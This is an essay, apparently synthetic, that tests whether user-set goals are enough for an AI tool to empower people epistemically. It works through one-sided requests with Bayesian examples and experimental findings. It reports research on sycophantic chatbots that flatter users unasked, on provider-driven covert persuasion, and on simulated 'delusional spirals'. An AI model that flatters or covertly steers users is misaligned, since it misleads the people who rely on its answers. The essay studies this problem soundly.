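# When Users Ask AI to Confirm What They Already Believe: An Objection to User-Set Goals as the Mark of Epistemic Empowerment

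## The criterion and the requests that challenge it

An AI system empowers people epistemically when it leaves them better able to find out what is true, weigh reasons and make up their own minds. The usual contrast is manipulation, in which a system changes what people believe or do by bypassing their judgment. The two can look alike from the outside, because the same true and well-timed remark may help one person think and steer another.

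People who study AI persuasion have wanted a way to draw this line for some time. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes lists one possible defence in which society learns to tell manipulative systems from usefully informative ones, then bans the manipulative ones or attaches disclaimers to them. But *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of open problems with AI systems that act on a user's behalf, concludes that current frameworks do not reliably separate helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation.

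One proposal, the user-direction criterion, is that an AI tool is epistemically empowering when its goal is set by the user rather than the provider (the company or body that builds or runs the system). Applying this criterion doesn't require a theory of manipulation. A chatbot meets it when a student tells it to quiz her on organic chemistry, because she set the goal. The same chatbot fails if the provider has quietly tuned it to give her a good opinion of a certain textbook publisher.

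Users can set strange goals, such as having an AI agree with them, argue one side, or leave out the evidence for the other side. An AI that obeys still meets the criterion, but it is hard to see how it has helped anyone think.

### Near relatives of the criterion

Several published proposals come close to this criterion. Reisman and Whitt (2024), in *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, treat "whom does it serve?" as the essential question about any AI assistant. They define "agentiality" as the degree to which a system has real authority to represent its user, and distinguish it from capability because a very capable assistant may work mainly for the platform. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note on tools for better decisions, distinguishes tools that inform people and help them act as they want from "fallen angels", similar tools that constrain or manipulate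 choices. Its general view is that people should make decisions that are better "by their own lights", even though some of those decisions will be bad for the world.

The closest thing in practice is probably a pair of rules at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public rulebook for its models, which makes truthfulness and objectivity defaults that an explicit instruction can override. A ChatGPT user may therefore switch objectivity off. OpenAI, however, commits never to use system messages, the standing instructions a provider places ahead of a conversation, to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products. OpenAI revised the rulebook on October 29, 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists human agency and faithfulness to human intent among the five values that now organize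 it.

These related proposals differ somewhat from the user-direction criterion. Reisman and Whitt borrow from the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees who owe a client good faith, care and loyalty, and a trustee who owes care does not do everything the client says. Forethought's note is about decisions people would endorse. Serving a person usually means doing what she typed, but the two differ when a request is one-sided. In those cases, the criterion read plainly favors doing what she typed.

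### Why it appeals

The biggest advantage of the user-direction criterion is that nobody has to judge what is true to apply it. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes instead to track "asymmetric persuasion", meaning how good an AI is at persuading people of true things compared with how good it is at persuading them of anything. To measure that, someone must decide which claims are true. This is easy for the boiling point of ethanol, but the effect of immigration on wages is contested, and interested parties would have a reason to seek control over whoever decides. The same essay warns that laws against blatant AI falsehoods, useful if courts applied them well, could become a tool for pushing political agendas. The user-direction criterion avoids these problems because it depends on who instructed the system to do what, although this can be hard to establish,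 since outsiders seldom know everything a provider has trained into a model.

It also fits the ordinary idea that adults run their own lives. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of the social good, it would end up judging moral questions at a very broad level. Anthropic tells its Claude models that they may voice concern when someone chooses a risky personal venture, but should respect that the decision belongs to that person. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) discuss a user who sincerely wants to explore the flat-Earth theory. They suggest that the AI could by default add context about society's stake in the matter and leave the user in control.

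The criterion also identifies covert persuasion well. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points to advertisers, platform operators and model developers who shape an assistant's behavior through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives. They can do this without making the assistant say anything false. For example, an assistant that truthfully mentions only the merits of a sponsor's mattress would pass a fact-check but fail the user-direction criterion. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, describes the danger to autonomy as one of "externally controlled choice architectures", arrangements of options that someone else has designed to push the chooser in a direction. If outside control is the danger, it makes sense to ask who set the goal.

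Other tests for covert influence miss the same problem, though. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that influence is suspect if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing it, or if the person would be upset to learn of it. A user who asked for a one-sided answer already knows about the influence and has no reason to be upset. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several things from which an AI's intention might be inferred: its designers, the product, the user, or the foreseeable effect of the system. The user-direction criterion is based on the user and the provider, whereas the objection is based on the effect.

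### Three kinds of one-sided request

A one-sided request is a user's instruction to confirm a belief, argue only one side, or leave out contrary evidence. Typical prompts look like this:

- **Confirm a belief:** "I'm sure my landlord is overcharging me for heating. Tell me I'm right."
- **Argue only one side:** "Make the strongest case for lowering the voting age. Don't give me the other side."
- **Leave out contrary evidence:** "Summarize the research on intermittent fasting, but skip the studies where it didn't work."

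A request to confirm a belief fixes the conclusion before the AI has looked at anything. A request to argue for a belief fixes only which side the AI takes, so a reader may still notice that the case is weak. A request to omit evidence is perhaps the most misleading of the three, because the result reads like a survey of the field. If the user rereads the fasting summary six months later, nothing in it need remind her that she asked for evidence to be left out. An AI can often argue one side or omit evidence without writing anything untrue, but if the landlord is charging the correct amount, it can confirm the user's belief only by saying something false.

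Complying with these requests is not sycophancy, which is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users who have not asked for it. Suppose two people receive the same reply, "Yes, he's overcharging you." One had typed the landlord prompt above. The other had pasted in her bills and asked whether the charge was correct, and the AI had picked up on her irritation and gone along with it. Only the second reply is sycophantic. Anthropic draws a related distinction between instructed outputs, which a user or business customer explicitly requested, and uninstructed ones, which rest on the model's own judgment, and it generally holds the uninstructed ones to a higher standard. OpenAI lets an assistant adapt its tone to a user's manner without explicit instruction, but not its truthfulness or objectivity. Some cases are unclear, such as when a user writes "always be supportive" into her settings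 in March and has forgotten it by November.

A tool that flatters users without being asked serves a goal they didn't set, one that most likely came from how the provider trained it. It therefore doesn't count as empowering under the user-direction criterion, and proof that sycophancy harms people doesn't show that the criterion is too permissive. Most experiments on agreeable AI have studied sycophancy, so applying their results to one-sided requests requires a further argument.

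One-sided requests also differ from motivated reasoning, though the two often occur together. Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by a wish to reach a particular conclusion and not only by a wish to be accurate. The standard account, psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. Accuracy goals lead people to think harder and more carefully, while directional goals lead them to search memory and choose rules of inference in ways that favor the conclusion they want. Kunda's account places an important limit on this bias, because people try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer and draw the desired conclusion only if they can find enough support for it.

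If Kunda is right about the limit, an AI that supplies supporting reasons on request could loosen it. A person who would once have run out of plausible reasons and reluctantly changed her mind can now get more in a few seconds. This is an inference from Kunda's theory, not something she tested. Also, not every one-sided request comes from motivated reasoning. A debating student who asks for the case for a lower voting age may not care whether it is lowered.

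### One sentence, three purposes

A woman is thinking of leaving her job for a start-up. She types "give me only the reasons this is right", and the AI lists the equity, the chance to learn faster, her boredom in her current job and the founders' track record. She has asked the AI to argue one side and, with the word "only", to leave out the reasons against. At least three situations could explain her request.

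(a) She is still deciding. The offer expires on Friday and she will use the list to help her choose.

(b) She has decided. She signed last week, it is three in the morning, and she wants to steady her nerves.

(c) She has decided and now has to persuade her husband, who is worried about the mortgage.

The request works against its purpose only in (a). There she wants to choose well, and the list can barely help her do that, because an AI told to produce supporting reasons would have produced some whether or not the move was wise. In (b) she wants to feel calm, and the list may well help. Calling the tool epistemically empowering in that case is generous, but the tool does her thinking no obvious harm. In (c) she needs a brief, and the list gives her one. She would be wise to ask for her husband's likely objections too, but omitting them only makes the brief incomplete, which is a smaller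 fault than working against her purpose.

The user-direction criterion gives the same result in all three cases because she set the goal in each. Other measures of control also have trouble here. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, lists signs that a user keeps control. Among them are that she processes information and makes her own decisions, and that she tends to make the value-laden choices, which in this study include major life decisions. The woman in (a) shows both signs, since she will read the list and make the decision herself.

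The AI sees the same eight words in each situation. It could ask her which one she is in, but she may not know. On Kunda's account, it is unsurprising that someone who badly wants to go can tell herself that she has already decided and is only looking for courage, when a good argument against the move would still stop her.

### What "self-defeating" means here

In case (a) the woman has a self-defeating goal, meaning that pursuing it makes the aim it was meant to serve harder to achieve. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit calls a theory about what people should aim at "indirectly individually self-defeating" when a person who tries to achieve its aims will, on the whole, achieve them worse. The usual example is someone who cares only about her own happiness and is less happy than she would be if she cared about her friends. Parfit does not conclude that such a theory must be false,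 because a theory on which she should be as happy as possible also implies that she should, if she can, stop pursuing happiness so single-mindedly.

This use of "self-defeating" differs from Parfit's in two ways. First, in his cases a person loses the same thing she pursues, happiness. The woman with the job offer has two aims. She fully achieved the goal she typed, a list of favorable reasons, but this worked against her underlying aim of choosing well. Second, Parfit assessed whole theories and the lasting dispositions of people who try to follow them, while the assessment here is of a single instruction given on a single evening. The same instruction can therefore be self-defeating in (a) and sensible in (c).

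One feature of Parfit's account does carry over, which is that the request fails by the woman's own standard. Nobody has to know whether the start-up will succeed, or have a view on how cautious a person with a mortgage should be, to say that a one-sided list is a poor tool for someone trying to choose. An objector who relied on an outside verdict about the start-up would again need a judge of truth, which the criterion usefully avoids.

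Writers on AI have noticed similar conflicts. Marchal and colleagues observe that a user's wish to satisfy her curiosity quickly can undermine her longer-term ability to understand a subject, and that an AI that serves only that wish may reinforce false beliefs. *AI and My Values* (2026), an interview study, warns that an AI can mirror a person's values perfectly and still act against her interests. The warning is mostly about systems that might have hidden objectives. In case (a), the user's own instruction does the damage, so no hidden objective is needed.

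### The objection, premise by premise

The objection runs as follows.

1. When the user, and not the provider, sets the goal an AI tool pursues, the tool is epistemically empowering.
2. A user who makes a one-sided request sets the tool's goal by making it.
3. Some users who make one-sided requests are still trying to find out what is true or what to do, and a tool that complies makes this harder for them.
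4. A tool that makes it harder for someone to find out what she is trying to find out does not epistemically empower her.
5. Some stricter test would avoid the mistake without doing users greater harm.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the tool empowers the woman in case (a). Premises 3 and 4 imply that it does not empower some users like her. At least one of the four must be false, and the objector rejects premise 1, the criterion itself. Premise 5 makes the counterexample a reason to adopt a different criterion. The objection is to the claim that user direction is enough for empowerment. Someone who held that user direction is necessary but not enough could accept every step.

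Premise 3 is the argument's main factual premise, and it combines a claim about people with a claim about effects. If hardly anyone makes one-sided requests while still undecided, the premise may be true but matter little. If people who ask for a one-sided list discount it properly when they read it, the list may do them no harm, and the premise is doubtful. Premise 4 is close to a definition. A defender of the criterion could reject it by saying that empowerment is only control over one's own thinking, whatever the results. That position is consistent, but it makes a person who uses her control to shut out contrary evidence a model of epistemic empowerment, and few people who want AI to empower anyone would accept that.

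Three replies deserve more attention, and each rejects a different premise. The reply from reflective aims rejects premise 2, on the grounds that the goal that counts is the one the user would endorse after informed and calm reflection, which her typed request may not express. The reply that one-sided argument can aid inquiry rejects premise 3, or at least its second half, because an undecided person may need a strong case for one side to think against. The reply that paternalism is worse is compatible with premises 2 to 4 but rejects premise 5. The stricter tests that have been proposed would require a good deal of the AI. Advait Sarkar, for instance, has argued that AI should challenge its users rather than comply with them, and Abraham and Čučkov (2026) build on his proposal of a "provocateur" in place of the compliant assistant. A provocateur would not just give the woman her list. But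 it would have to treat all three situations alike or guess which one she was in, and if it is three in the morning and she has already signed the contract, she may have good reason not to want to be challenged.

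## Why an answer ordered in advance is weak evidence

The harm a one-sided list does to the woman who is still deciding about the start-up depends on how she uses it. If she fully takes into account that she asked for a one-sided list, she learns very little from it, but it doesn't deceive her. If she overlooks this, she can become almost certain of something false. Simple probability theory shows how large both effects are, which bears directly on premise 3, the claim that an obedient tool makes it harder for some undecided users to find out what they want to know.

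### When the answer would have been the same anyway

The standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a probability of 75% has odds of 3 to 1. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 50% chance that her landlord overcharges her for heating, which is odds of 1 to 1. She then learns that her neighbor, in an identical apartment, pays a third less. If she would expect this in 60% of cases where the landlord is overcharging and 20% of cases where he isn't, the likelihood ratio is 3. Her odds become 3 to 1, so she should now be 75% confident that he overcharges her.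 As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains, relevant evidence has to discriminate between a hypothesis being true and its being false.

Now suppose she types "Tell me I'm right" to an AI that obeys every such instruction. The probability that it replies "You're right" is 100% whether or not the landlord is overcharging her. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and multiplying her odds by 1 doesn't change them. This holds no matter how confident or well written the reply is, and whatever she believed beforehand.

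*The Bottom Line*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the same point with two people who each write down which of two boxes contains a diamond. A curious inquirer examines the boxes first, so her conclusion depends on what they are like. A clever arguer writes whatever the higher-paying owner wants, so his conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. Similarly, the AI's reply to the tenant is evidence only of what she typed.

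Real assistants sometimes refuse to confirm a belief. If an assistant confirms every true belief and nine out of ten false ones, its "You're right" has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1, which should raise the tenant's confidence from 50% to just under 53%. The refusal she hopes not to get would be much more informative. It would show that her belief is false, because this assistant always confirms true ones.

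### True facts picked for one side

A request to argue one side or leave out contrary evidence is harder to analyze, because the AI can obey without writing anything false. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, returns to the clever arguer and supposes that the law forbids him to lie but lets him leave things out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. Each thing he says is good evidence, so he could seemingly make a listener believe anything if he had enough signs to choose from. Yudkowsky answers that the listener should update on the fact that a speaker who chooses his statements in this way mentioned a blue stamp, and not on the blue stamp alone.

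The same report can support very different conclusions depending on how its contents were selected. In Yudkowsky's example, a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If she chose those three flips before tossing the coin, the probability that it favors heads is 89%. If she reported every head she saw, the other seven flips were tails and the probability is 6%. If she would have named three heads whenever at least three came up, the probability is 59%.

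The same reasoning applies to an AI that supports a user's claim with true facts. Suppose each relevant fact favors the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. The claim is false, and the user starts out 50% confident in it. The AI looks at two facts and reports one that favors her claim, if it can find one.

When she reads a favorable fact, she should ask how likely the AI was to find one. If her claim is true, both facts go against it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the AI finds at least one favorable fact with probability 0.84. If her claim is false, those probabilities are 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.64. The likelihood ratio is 0.84/0.64, or about 1.31, so her belief should rise to 56.8%. If she ignores the selection and treats the fact as if the AI had picked it at random, she uses a ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and her belief rises to 60%.

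The gap is small here because two facts don't give the AI much choice. With ten facts, it can find a favorable one 99.99% of the time if the claim is true and 99.4% of the time if it is false, so finding one means almost nothing. The gap also widens as the user asks again and gets fresh facts each time:

| Facts the AI can choose from | Favorable answers read | Correct belief | Belief if she ignores the selection |
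|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 56.8% | 60% |
| 2 | 5 | 80% | 88% |
| 10 | 1 | 50.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 5 | 50.7% | 88% |

The mistake in the last column is selection neglect, the failure to account for how the evidence one sees was selected. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe the same error in people who treat an agreeable chatbot's examples as a fair sample.

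Failing to find support is much more informative than finding it. If neither of two facts favors the claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.16 divided by 0.36, and belief should fall from 50% to about 31%. If none of ten does, belief should fall below 2%. An AI that reported finding nothing would therefore tell the user a great deal. But an AI told to argue for a claim will usually find something to write, even if it is weak, and the user may not notice that a weak list is a kind of failure to find support.

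The length of the list can matter too. In a comment on his essay, Yudkowsky argues that a listener's confidence should rise while the clever arguer keeps producing points, then drop sharply when he says "Therefore", because he evidently has no more. Suppose a user knows that the AI considered ten facts and listed every favorable one. If the list has three items, the other seven facts were unfavorable, and she should be only about 16% confident. A reader who considers only the three favorable facts will be 77% confident. But chatbots seldom mention how many facts they left out, and if a chatbot always writes five bullet points, the length of its list is uninformative.

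Selected evidence can still be strong. Suppose the AI finds a document showing that the landlord billed at twice the legal rate, and that any given document would show this with probability 0.2 if he is overcharging and 0.001 if he isn't (through a clerical error, perhaps). A document picked at random would have a likelihood ratio of 200. If the AI picked it out of ten, the ratio is still about 90, enough to raise the tenant's confidence that the landlord is overcharging from 50% to nearly 99%. Selection ruins weak evidence, the sort that is easy to find on either side of a question, such as most of the reasons for joining a start-up.

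### What a careful reader loses

A reader who makes all these corrections is still worse off than if she had asked for something better. Suppose she has to accept or reject a claim that is as likely to be true as false. If she sees all ten facts and goes with the majority, flipping a coin to break ties, she will be right about 73% of the time. If the AI shows her one fact at random, she will be right 60% of the time. If it shows her a favorable fact picked from the ten, or admits that it found none, she will be right 50.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

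This matters for premise 3. A perfectly careful reader will find it harder to learn the truth from a one-sided answer than from the balanced answer she could have had for the same effort, but no harder than if she had asked nothing. To show that compliance leaves people worse off than silence would, the objector therefore has to assume that readers are less than perfectly careful.

Some philosophers have thought that a person could give herself a belief she wanted by choosing which evidence to look at. Parfit suggested in 2011 that someone trying to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Bernhard Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that this can't work for someone who reasons well and knows what she is doing. A reader who picks up a creationist book already expects it to contain some awkward facts for evolutionary theory,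 and her present opinion should take them into account. The book should move her toward creationism only if its facts are more impressive than she expected, and away from it if they are less impressive. Salow compares her to a juror who has heard only the prosecution. The juror knew the prosecutor would bring up incriminating facts, so an ordinary amount of them shouldn't persuade him.

In the worked example, the AI has two facts to choose from and finds a favorable one 74% of the time, counting both the cases where the claim is true and those where it is false. Finding one raises the user's belief by 6.8 points. The other 26% of the time the AI finds nothing, and her belief falls by 19.2 points. Weighted by how often they happen, these changes cancel out, so she cannot expect asking to make her more confident on average. Salow's general proof depends on a disputed principle, that a person's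 evidence always settles what her evidence is. But the alleged counterexamples involve cases like a white wall under a red light, which have little to do with asking a chatbot for a list.

A result in economics shows that selection can still change what a careful reader does. In the main example of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must report the result honestly. If he runs a perfect investigation, the judge convicts 30% of the time. He does better with one that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three-sevenths of the innocent. It then incriminates 60% of all defendants, half of them guilty. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely, so she convicts all of them, even though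 she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Her average belief in guilt is still 30%, because she is certain that the other 40% of defendants are innocent. The prosecutor can't raise that average, but he can choose an investigation that brings her belief to the threshold for conviction as often as possible.

The woman with the job offer could do this to herself. Suppose she starts at 50% and will accept once she is 55% confident that the job is right. If the AI has two facts to choose from, a favorable answer takes her to 56.8%, and she will get one 64% of the time even if the job is wrong for her. A single fact picked at random would take her over the line only 40% of the time in that case. (If the job is right for her, selection raises the figure from 60% to 84%.)

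There are two differences between her and the judge. First, Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't conceal a result once he has it, whereas an AI obeying a one-sided request does conceal results. This matters less if the woman knows the AI's rule for concealing them, because she can then treat the whole procedure as one flawed investigation. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) makes a related point about AI companies, which can't weigh each question as it arrives but can fix in training how a model turns what it learns into what it tells people. The second and more important difference is that the judge has to accept an investigation designed by someone who wants something else, while the woman designs her own. A judge who could choose would ask for a perfect investigation, since she only wants the right verdict, and the woman has no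 reason to ask for less if she only wants to choose well.

### Simulated conversations with a flattering chatbot

The calculations so far concern one answer or a handful. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated long conversations in which a chatbot flatters a user who updates her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' theorem. The user wants to know the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

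1. The user voices an opinion. She picks it at random in proportion to her current confidence, so if she is 70% sure of "yes", she voices "yes" 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each favors the false answer with probability 0.4 and the true one with probability 0.6, as in the worked example.
3. The bot picks a reply. At a certain rate, which may be anything from 0 to 100%, it flatters the user by giving whichever reply will most increase her confidence in the opinion she just voiced. The rest of the time it truthfully reports one of the two facts at random.
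4. The user updates her belief, using her own picture of how the bot picks its replies. Then the next round starts.

A flattering reply makes her more confident in the opinion she voiced, so she is more likely to voice it again and get more support for it, even though the bot isn't trying to convince her of either answer.

Chandra and colleagues started every user at 50% and ran 100 rounds per conversation. They tried flattery rates from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, with 10,000 simulated conversations at each. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user ever became at least 99% confident of the false answer.

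They also varied the bot and the user. A fabricating bot could invent a fact when it wanted to flatter, while a factual bot could only choose between the two true ones. A naive user assumed that the bot was always impartial. An informed user knew that it might flatter her, and understood how it would go about it, but not how often it did so. She began by treating every rate as equally likely, then learned about the bot and the question together. Each combination produced significantly more spirals than an impartial bot did, over these ranges:

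| User | Bot | Flattery rates with significantly more spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Fabricating | 10% and above |
| Naive | Factual | 10% and above |
| Informed | Fabricating | 10% to 50% |
| Informed | Factual | 20% and above |

Naive users did worst with the fabricating bot. When it always flattered them, half of them spiraled, because its replies contained no information about the truth and the outcome depended on which opinion they happened to voice first. A comparison bot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also led naive users astray, but less often at every rate, so fabrication alone did not explain all the harm. Limiting the flattering bot to true facts reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them.

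Informed users spiraled much less often. On average they worked out roughly how biased the bot was, and if it flattered them most of the time, they stopped listening and stayed near 50%, so the fabricating bot did less damage when it flattered them at least 60% of the time. The factual bot misled informed users more than the fabricating one did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selectively chosen facts are harder to detect as biased than invented ones. They cite an estimate that leading models flatter users 50% to 70% of the time, which is within the range where a factual bot misleads even informed users.

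These are simulations of ideal reasoners, so they can't show how often real people spiral. The rates also depend on settings that Chandra and colleagues chose somewhat arbitrarily, though they report that the overall pattern holds across settings. The simulations do establish that neither true facts nor a general warning about flattery is enough to protect a user, even one who reasons without error.

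### Does this apply to someone who gave the order?

The simulated bot flattered without being asked, and the informed user struggled because she didn't know how often it was doing so. By contrast, someone who typed "give me only the reasons this is right" knows that the AI is selecting reasons, and for which side, because she told it to.

In theory this protects her very well. In the earlier example, where the AI has two facts to choose from and the user's claim is false, her odds are multiplied by 1.31 in 64% of cases and by 0.44 in the other 36%, which averages to exactly 1. Her odds therefore stay at 1 to 1 on average, however long she keeps asking. At most one such user in 99 can ever reach odds of 99 to 1, because otherwise the average would be higher. Chandra's informed user has this protection only on average over all the flattery rates she thought possible, so a bot with one particular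 rate can mislead her more often. A user who ignores the selection has no protection. If the AI has ten facts to choose from each time, twelve favorable answers in a row will take her past 99% confidence, and she has a 93% chance of getting them.

An explicit one-sided request should therefore be safer than bias the user hasn't noticed. This counts in favor of the user-direction criterion, which treats the two differently. But the protection depends on three things.

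A user can discount an answer she ordered only if she remembers ordering it. Salow sets aside the case of someone who asks a friend to tell her in a year that she is popular, knowing she will have forgotten the request by then. He grants that this could work, because she will lack the information she needs to discount what the friend says. A standing instruction in a chatbot's settings can have the same effect if the user forgets it, even if she never planned to.

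She also has to give enough weight to the fact that she ordered the answer. Salow notes that people generally make too little allowance for how their evidence was selected, and that Parfit's strategy might succeed for that reason. Some evidence suggests that people do better with AI. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) offer a simple model in which users who expect slanted advice correct for it, so slant distorts their choices only when there is more of it than they are used to. In their experiment with 1,500 people, a chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet people with opposite leanings made more similar choices after talking to it. When the researchers prompted the chatbot to be more slanted, this convergence largely disappeared, but people's choices didn't move further apart.

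That is encouraging, but the participants hadn't asked for the slant, and their chatbot still raised some opposing arguments. Choices converged more when it raised a larger share of them. An AI that follows a request for only supporting arguments leaves the opposing ones out, so even a user who corrects for the slant has much less to learn from.

The third condition, that the user knows roughly how much the AI had to choose from, is probably the hardest to meet. Suppose she remembers her order and takes it seriously, but thinks the AI picked from two facts when it really picked from ten. After five favorable answers she will be about 80% confident, when she should be 50.7% confident. Her error is still more than three quarters as large as a completely naive reader's. A chatbot trained on a large part of the internet can draw on far more than ten considerations about start-ups, and its user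 has no way to count them. People who ask a friend for one-sided encouragement have a better idea of how much the friend knows.

### Which purposes the request defeats

Asking for only one side defeats the purpose if the user wants to find out whether she is right. If the woman is still deciding, the list is close to useless when she discounts it correctly and harmful when she doesn't, unless the AI finds something that would be very unlikely if she were wrong or honestly reports that it found little. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every argument as filtered. A user who already knows the case against her belief is in a better position, and can reasonably ask for the case for it, just as a court hears both sides.

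The case is less clear when someone wants comfort. Salow observes that the more obviously someone fishes for compliments, the less the compliments mean and the more it hurts not to get them. If the woman who signed last week wants the list to convince her that she chose well, she faces the same problem as the woman who is still deciding, since the list would have looked much the same if she had chosen badly. But she may only want to stop going over the risks at night, and a reminder of the reasons she already had can help with that even if it isn't evidence that she chose well.

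Rehearsing an argument doesn't raise this problem. The woman who has to persuade her husband isn't asking the AI whether the move is wise, so it doesn't matter that its answer can't tell her. Her husband is the one who needs to discount the list, and he knows she is arguing for the move. The problem would come later, if the start-up began to struggle and she had to decide whether to stay. She might then go back to the list in her chat history and treat it as evidence, though it would be no better as evidence than when she asked for it.

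## What one-sided answers do to people's beliefs

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists found that people who know they are reading only one side discount what they read too little on average, even right after someone has told them what is missing. In theory, they could discount it enough to avoid harm.

### Readers who know they have half the case

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and Tversky gave 137 students short accounts of six legal disputes. In one, a union official was suing a drugstore chain for false arrest because a manager had called the police on him for talking to employees on the shop floor. Some students read the background and both sides' arguments, then voted on each case as jurors. The others read the background with one side's arguments or none, then guessed how many of 20 fully informed jurors had voted for the plaintiff.

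Correcting for the missing side should have been very easy. The researchers told the students repeatedly, aloud and in writing, that the jurors had seen both sides. Neither side's arguments added facts to the background, and most of the arguments were predictable. Even so, students who read only the plaintiff's arguments guessed 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who read only the defendant's guessed 9.5. Students who read both guessed 11.3.

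The one-sided readers were also more confident. When the researchers asked for a range they were 90% certain contained the true number, one-sided readers gave ranges about 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for people who had read both sides. Their accuracy didn't justify this, since students who had read only the plaintiff's side were less accurate than the two-sided readers, and those who had read only the defendant's side were equally accurate. Brenner and colleagues think that a consistent story makes people confident, and that hearing the other side makes the story less consistent.

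In a later version, 203 students watched actors deliver closing arguments of nearly four minutes each. Students who heard only the plaintiff's side and those who heard only the defendant's differed by 4.9 votes out of 20. In the written version, the bias was worst when both sides had strong, evenly matched arguments, which is probably often true of the decisions people lose sleep over.

Before guessing, some students rated whether they expected the missing arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This cut the bias by more than half, from a gap of 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average they expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker, so people seem to be biased mainly because they don't think about the other side unless something prompts them to. A chatbot could still give a user the one-sided list she wanted, then ask her the same question.

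*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested for the same selection neglect using numbers instead of arguments. It studied sources that pass on information only if it fits what their audience already believes. Suppose a reader has to estimate the average of six numbers between 50 and 150. She guesses that it is above 100, and a source then shows her only the numbers above 100, which are 110, 130 and 130. Their average is 123, but the three numbers she can't see must be 100 or less. If they are about 70 each, the true average is about 97. Enke found that a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information they were shown.

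Enke's 2017 draft also reports that some people corrected fully for the missing information, while many gave exactly the answer they would have given if nothing were missing. If this carries over to one-sided requests, the average effect will be misleading, because the same list could be harmless to one undecided user and take another most of the way to certainty.

Premise 3 depends on the claim that knowing about a slant doesn't fully protect a reader, and these experiments are the best evidence for it. The researchers chose which side people saw, however, and someone who asks for a one-sided answer herself might be more alert to the slant. But Brenner's students had no stake in the union official's lawsuit, and people with a stake may do worse. Debaters, for example, can come to believe the side they were assigned.

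### Questions that work like orders

Many people who get one-sided answers don't realize they have asked for them. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) ran 21 studies with 9,906 people, mostly about web searches. They asked participants what search terms they would use to learn about a topic such as caffeine and health. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned to one side, as "caffeine health risks" does. The lean correlated weakly with what people already believed (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was somewhat stronger (0.34) when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

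In four of the studies, Leung and Urminsky asked people why they had chosen their search terms, and only 5% to 11% said it was to confirm a belief. But if someone types "risks", a search engine built to return the most relevant pages will mostly return pages about risks.

Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Beliefs then differed in the direction of the search term on all six topics, by 0.29 standard deviations (for crime rates) to 1.39 (for nuclear energy). When the researchers showed everyone the same balanced results under different caffeine search terms, beliefs did not differ, so the wording alone did not cause the effect.

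An early version of ChatGPT had similar effects. People who read its answers to opposite queries about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy ended up about half a standard deviation apart, even though the answers mentioned the opposing view. Slanted search results can also change what people do. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those assigned to search for caffeine's benefits took home a caffeinated drink rather than a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks.

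Chatbots may lead people to ask more biased questions. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 people to research controversial topics such as student debt, and found that they entered more biased queries into an AI search tool than into a conventional search engine. In a second experiment with 213 people, an AI that shared the user's opinion increased this bias.

A person who types "caffeine health risks" has steered the answer, so the user-direction criterion counts the tool as under her direction. But she doesn't remember asking for a one-sided answer, so she doesn't know to discount it. A defender of the criterion can fairly reply that her goal was to learn about caffeine, and that a tool that gives her only the risks doesn't serve that goal.

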